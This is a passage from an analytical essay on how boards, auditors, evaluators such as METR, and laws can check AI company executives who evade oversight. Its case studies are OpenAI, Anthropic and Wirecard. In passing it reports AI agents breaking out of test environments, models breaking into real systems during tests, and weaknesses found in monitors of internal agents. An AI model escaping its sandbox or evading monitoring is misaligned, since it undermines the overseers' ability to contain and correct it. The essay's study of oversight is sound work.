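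None of these people could outvote the board, but they could take away staff and money, which would have left it little to govern. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats in the settlement, and only D'Angelo stayed on.

OpenAI's directors gave almost no public explanation for firing Sam Altman in 2023, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had acted in secret because it expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine it if he found out. That fear was reasonable, but secrecy also prevented the directors from winning over major investors or making sure the interim chief executive would support them.

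The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also criticised the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

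The review had access to far more evidence than outsiders do, but OpenAI has not published the full findings. The directors who commissioned it had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return. The review's account doesn't necessarily conflict with Toner's, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive's word without being able to name a particular safety failure.

These events are an imperfect test of whether a board can stop an evader, because nobody has established that Altman was one. Proof that a chief executive had stolen model weights might have turned the staff against him. The case does suggest that before directors dismiss a popular founder, they need evidence they can show to employees, a successor who has agreed to stay, and independent investigators whose findings people will believe. The board can suspend a chief executive under suspicion with pay while those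 investigators work, which is a smaller step for staff to accept than a dismissal.

The board's composition also mattered, because Altman and Brockman were two of the six directors, so a majority of four required all the others to agree. If each of those four had an independent 80% chance of supporting a justified dismissal, the chance that all four would do so was only 41%. If the board had consisted of only those four, three votes would have been enough, and the chance of dismissal would have been 82%. Directors influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but each seat held by the chief executive or a close ally makes removal harder.

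### OpenAI's board after the restructuring

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares at the time, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors.

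OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can order safety measures, including halting a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, joined the foundation's board but not the company's.

The committee's power to halt a release is clearer than the powers the 2023 board had used, and stopping one release probably provokes less resistance than dismissing a leader. But when the new structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would often have been checking their own decisions. The committee also needs to know what to halt, and OpenAI's framework gives it no auditors of its own.

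OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. Their shares are now worth far more, so they have more to lose from a crisis and perhaps more reason to side with whoever promises to end it quickly.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic has tried to keep the people who run the company from choosing its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. This addresses the problem that Khanna, Kim and Lu identified, because most directors don't owe their seats to the chief executive.

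Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated October 26, 2026, revealed a second centre of power, the company's seven co-founders. Through a holding company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything other than the trust's directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their shares, but lose it after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company.

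On paper, the trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if he and the other six founders objected. The founders' vote could still decide other matters put to shareholders. Public shareholders would have too little say to help either side much. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so its value in a dispute would depend heavily on whose consent an amendment needed.

The founders' vote protects the company from investors who might want to replace its leaders with people less concerned about safety. It would also protect founders who had become the danger themselves, and nobody can know in advance which situation will arise.

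Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on April 29, 2026, gave the trust its powers over outside reviews of Risk Reports and committed Anthropic to briefing it regularly. The outside reviews are the most useful addition, because the briefings come from the people the trust oversees. A chief executive who wanted a lenient reviewer would now need the trustees to approve the choice. The trustees can also ask for a review without proving that anything is wrong, so they can act on a suspicion alone.

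Nobody has publicly tested whether the directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would overrule the company's founders. Anthropic's staff chose to work for these founders, so dismissing one could provoke a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when most employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Boards at the other leading American developers have less clearly defined powers over releases. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute warns that it remains unclear which body within Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of executives. It advises the company to appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits. The institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

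| Company | Grade for governance and accountability | Published power of the board or another independent body over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Board and trust must approve in limited cases |
| OpenAI | C | Safety and Security Committee can halt it |
| Google DeepMind | C- | Unclear |
| Meta | D+ | None stated in the framework |
| xAI | F | None defined |

The grades are only a rough guide to board power, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing. OpenAI's committee has a clearer power to halt a release than anyone at Anthropic outside management, yet OpenAI has the lower grade. A board also keeps its legal authority when a company's framework leaves it out, so Meta's directors could still order the company to withdraw a model.

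Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who defied him. Directors at such a company can still ask awkward questions, record their objections or resign in public, but the board can't be the final safeguard against the chief executive.

### Auditors who work for the board

Directors who want information that management hasn't selected can employ people to collect it. This is the main attraction of the internal audit units that Gomez and colleagues proposed for AI companies in December 2025. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve a plan of what to examine. The unit would work at three levels:

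- **Models.** Do the dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can really do, and do its safeguards work when someone tries to defeat them?
- **Systems.** Do access controls, logs and alerts work in daily operation, and could staff contain an incident?
- **Governance.** Did the right people take each decision with the right information, and did anyone override a control?

If a research director tells the board that a model passed its tests, a board without auditors can question the research director and perhaps a few subordinates. An auditor could compare the presentation with the raw results, ask the testers whether anyone had left out a test run, and report the findings to the board without showing them to the research director first. At Blue Bell, an auditor with that access would have quickly found the ten positive tests.

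But the unit must have the right task. Boeing's internal auditors did not examine aircraft safety, and they worked under the chief compliance officer, who reported partly to the chief executive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the gravest risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company decides who does this work, so it could comply without creating an independent audit unit.

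Audits are infrequent and slow, which seriously limits board oversight. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI releases are about 110 days apart, so a company could release three models between audits. They suggest unscheduled reviews after events such as a release without the required safety approval, but these take six to eight weeks. Such a review could expose a false test report before the next model is released, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying weights.

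Staffing is difficult too. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and an auditor hired from the safety team may have to judge controls they helped design. The proposal recommends a waiting period before such auditors review their old work. It favours a small internal unit that brings in outside specialists, whose involvement would also make the findings more credible. But every outsider who sees sensitive systems adds a security risk, and a chief executive could use that risk as an excuse to restrict access.

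An evader can also prepare for an audit that appears on an annual plan, so the board should reserve part of the unit's time for unannounced checks and keep executives from knowing what they will cover. Even good auditors will miss a lot, and in ACFE's study tips exposed far more frauds than internal audit did. Tips and audits work best together, because auditors can use a tip to decide where to look and then give the directors evidence that doesn't depend on one frightened employee.

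As with a compliance officer, most of this protection disappears if the chief executive decides the head of audit's appointment, pay or dismissal. The directors should make those decisions themselves and meet the head of audit regularly without executives present. They should also agree in advance that an urgent finding about the chief executive goes to a named independent director the same day, since the next board meeting could be two months away.

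## Checks from outside the company

An internal auditor whom the directors protect still draws a salary from the company and may own shares in it. Outsiders can be harder for a chief executive to control because she can't dismiss a prosecutor or a regulator, and either may be able to force the company to hand over evidence. At Siemens, the payments continued for three years after an internal warning and stopped when police searched the offices.

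Outsiders have weaknesses too. They don't see the company every day, so they miss the odd remark or sudden reassignment that makes a colleague suspicious. Many also depend on the company for fees or access. Their powers vary widely. An accounting firm can refuse to approve the accounts, but an evaluator invited by the company can do little more than leave and tell the public why.

The outside auditor, not the company, also needs to choose what to examine. Suppose a research director has falsified one of 40 test records. An auditor who reads ten at random has a 25% chance of picking the false one, but no chance if the director chooses the ten and leaves it out. If the director has kept a model out of the records, the auditor could read all 40 without learning that the model exists.

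### What outside auditors find

Accounting firms are the most common outside check, and they find few frauds. They exposed 10% of the large corporate frauds in the 2010 study by Dyck and colleagues. In ACFE's 2024 survey, they found only 3% of frauds, although more than four fifths of the victims had their accounts audited. Auditors miss frauds partly because they check samples of transactions to see whether the accounts are broadly right, and a theft can be too small to affect whether they are.

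Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in a fraud scandal in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in Asian bank accounts that a trustee managed. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

Auditors usually check a bank balance by asking the bank. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the company's cash, and relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard itself. After press allegations, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, which reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the business. Two Philippine banks then told EY that documents in their names were false, and EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Jan Marsalek, the chief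 operating officer, fled. Markus Braun, the chief executive, denied wrongdoing and went on trial in 2022.

Germany's financial regulator also failed as a check on Wirecard. In 2019 it temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists who had questioned the company's accounts.

EY mistakenly accepted evidence that came through people who had a reason to forge it. To avoid the same mistake, an auditor who uses computing bills to look for hidden training runs should get them directly from the cloud provider, not from the chief technology officer's office.

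Who pays the auditor also matters, and a randomised trial provides unusually good evidence of this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants there. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

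The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors. It also tested whether auditors reported their measurements truthfully, which is easier than finding something an executive has hidden. But an auditor who is afraid to report bad news is no use against an executive, however much access the auditor has.

### Companies under a monitor

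A monitor has more leverage than an ordinary auditor because a company that obstructs a monitor risks prosecution. But monitors are only partly independent of the company. In a typical US settlement, the company proposes several candidates, prosecutors choose one, and the company pays the monitor.

It is not clear whether monitors make companies less likely to offend again. In 2009 the US Congress's audit office found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its settlements, including those with monitors, helped reduce corporate crime. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the department before. That figure mixes companies that had monitors with companies that didn't. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, since prosecutors tend to impose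 monitors on the companies whose controls look worst.

Some companies have certainly broken the rules with a monitor in place or soon after:

- Biomet, an American maker of medical devices, settled a bribery case in 2012 and accepted a monitor. According to the Justice Department, it then kept using a Brazilian distributor that it knew had paid bribes. Its successor, Zimmer Biomet, settled again in 2017 and got another monitor.
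- Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, settled in 2019 and also accepted a monitor. In 2023 it pleaded guilty after breaching the agreement by not giving prosecutors all the evidence it had promised. Part of that evidence concerned its business in Iraq, and the public learned of it from journalists with a leaked internal report.

It is even less clear how often monitors catch executives, because monitors' reports usually stay secret, as they did at Siemens. A monitor's main task is to judge whether the company has repaired its compliance program, not to investigate whether the new chief executive is lying.

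### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit could range from running a few tests on a public model to searching a company's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
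| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with some non-public information | Heavy | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and decisions, in more detail | Little | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | None on matters that affect the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

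Only the top level of auditing is meant to be reliable when a company's leaders deceive the auditor. Auditors need more access at higher levels, which can include a model's internals, its training process, governance records, interviews with staff and information on how the company allocates computing power. Brundage and colleagues think this allocation matters particularly at the higher levels. A company that can't account for all its computing power may not understand its own activities, or someone may be trying to mislead the auditor.

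The paper also describes how an audit can be accurate and still mislead. A company runs many models at once, including internal versions with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is safe and never see a riskier internal model. The paper treats this as the auditor's own mistake, often unintentional, because the systems that are easiest to examine aren't always the riskiest. A leader could cause the same mistake deliberately by directing the auditor to the safest system.

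Practice at the end of 2025 was far from AAL-4. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and few could look inside a model. They produced one-off assessments under confidential contracts and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many contributors work at METR, so the rating isn't independent, though it is a low one.

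### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has since gone further than any other known evaluator of a leading AI company. Its reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 are the closest real examples of the audits that Brundage and colleagues want.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

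Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less faith in the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A review like this can reveal a bad argument, or a public report that looks better than the private one. It can't reveal a false test result that appears in both reports, because the reviewers had nothing to compare the result with.

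METR's November assessment was more thorough and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

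METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now the Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

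That defence is plausible, since rivals would value details of how a leading company trains its models. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or an executive. METR could at least say where the redactions affected its conclusions, which makes it harder for a dishonest leader to hide something than if the deletions were undisclosed.

Access to the private Risk Report revealed one discrepancy. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

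The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI-accelerated research at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, interpreted the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. At that point Anthropic was telling investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

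This doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic concealed anything. A central estimate just below two supports the public wording, and Anthropic gave METR the document that exposed the gap. But it does show how outside access can counter selective reporting, which is probably more common than outright lying.

### Whether METR could catch a leader who lies

A leader could have hidden something from METR in several ways. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it would not have noticed if a model behaved differently than its test scores suggested. METR put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

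Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was not meant to find secret training runs, and Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop it. But an auditor looking for a secret run would need much the same records, and these terms let the company withdraw them.

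METR also looks mainly for dangerous AI rather than dishonest executives. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that in a later three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Better monitoring might also catch an executive who uses agents to do something forbidden, unless the executive can turn the monitoring off.

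Anthropic's newer arrangement is more promising. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

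Staff are encouraged to talk to these researchers as they would to colleagues. These conversations may matter more than the laptops, because tips expose far more fraud than audits do. An engineer who has seen an executive copy model weights might find it easier to mention this to someone from METR over lunch than to file a formal report. She would need to know that the conversation was allowed, which is less clear now that OpenAI has dismissed a researcher who had dealt with an outside evaluator.

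Preparing records for outside reviewers can also uncover mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed some that the search had missed, including a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Nobody is known to have hidden this case, but a leader who wanted to hide it would have had to stop staff from assembling the files.

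Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has been open about this. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

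METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties have not silenced it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. The objection about authority is stronger. METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and a chief executive who feared what the evaluators were about to find could end the arrangement. Ending it would look terrible, but a chief executive might accept that to avoid a more damaging finding.

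Anthropic declined to give the full November report even to a committee of the British House of Commons. On December 4 the committee's chair asked again, this time for a confidential copy within a week (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic instead. Unlike a request from METR, a subpoena is backed by the threat of prosecution for executives who ignore it or destroy the evidence.

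### What the law lets outsiders see

Most AI laws still depend on what a company's management chooses to report. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | What outsiders get | Does it depend on management's reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework; serious incidents reported within 15 days | Almost entirely |
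| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework; serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Almost entirely |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Less, once audits begin |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate models | Partly |
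| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft, not law | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Least |

California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and bans materially false statements about such risks. These rules help against a leader who has to sign something but do little against one who makes sure nobody writes the assessment, and the state has no inspectors to notice that it is missing.

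New York's shorter deadline has the same limitation. The reporting period starts only once someone at the company recognises an incident, and a senior insider may be able to persuade colleagues that nothing happened.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Auditors can ask for records that no manager has volunteered. How much this adds will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. If the companies do, the evidence from Gujarat suggests that many audits will understate problems.

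The European Commission has stronger powers. It can require documents, fine a company that supplies false ones, and test a model or appoint experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. But its powers over models used only inside a company are in dispute. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments, some lawyers argued that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the exemption covers much of the work in which someone could build a secret loyalty into a model.

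The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving an outsider both a daily view of a company and government authority. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Its evaluators could still miss a secret that a few people kept off the company's systems, but a chief executive could not make them leave, as one could with METR's team.

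### Cost, leaks and misuse

Companies complain that monitors are expensive and have little reason to finish quickly. In May 2025 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to cap monitors' fees and to impose monitors only where the benefits outweigh the costs. This objection is weak for AI companies at the present scale. Even ten times the work of METR's November assessment would have occupied only about five people for a year.

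**Leaks.** Every outsider with access is another target for spies and hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and machines, as METR's team at Anthropic does. They can also check a log of who copied the weights without being able to copy them. Executives should not decide when security justifies keeping an evaluator out.

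**Capture.** Companies can influence the people who write the rules and those who enforce them. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that it would have been better than no bill. Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record on regulation. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and answer to a body that can revoke their accreditation. These measures would help with auditors but not with a captured legislature. Having several overseers also helps, since a company must then win over all of them. Wirecard's regulator was sympathetic to the company, for example, but a newspaper still exposed its fraud.

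**Misuse by the state.** A government with inspectors inside every leading AI company could use them to learn how to take control of the models, or to punish companies whose leaders it disliked. Forethought's report on coups treats heads of state as a danger alongside company executives, so little would be gained by moving unchecked power from one to the other. The best safeguard is to limit inspectors' powers. They could read records and question staff but not change a model or take its weights, and they could report to a legislature or a court as well as to the president's officials.

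Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, that auditing may be premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could prove false. She would rather see the evidence published so that researchers can develop better standards. This is a strong argument against relying on an auditor's verdict that a model is safe. It applies much less to deliberate evasion, because whether an executive deleted a test result or copied the weights is a question of fact, of a kind investigators have long experience answering.
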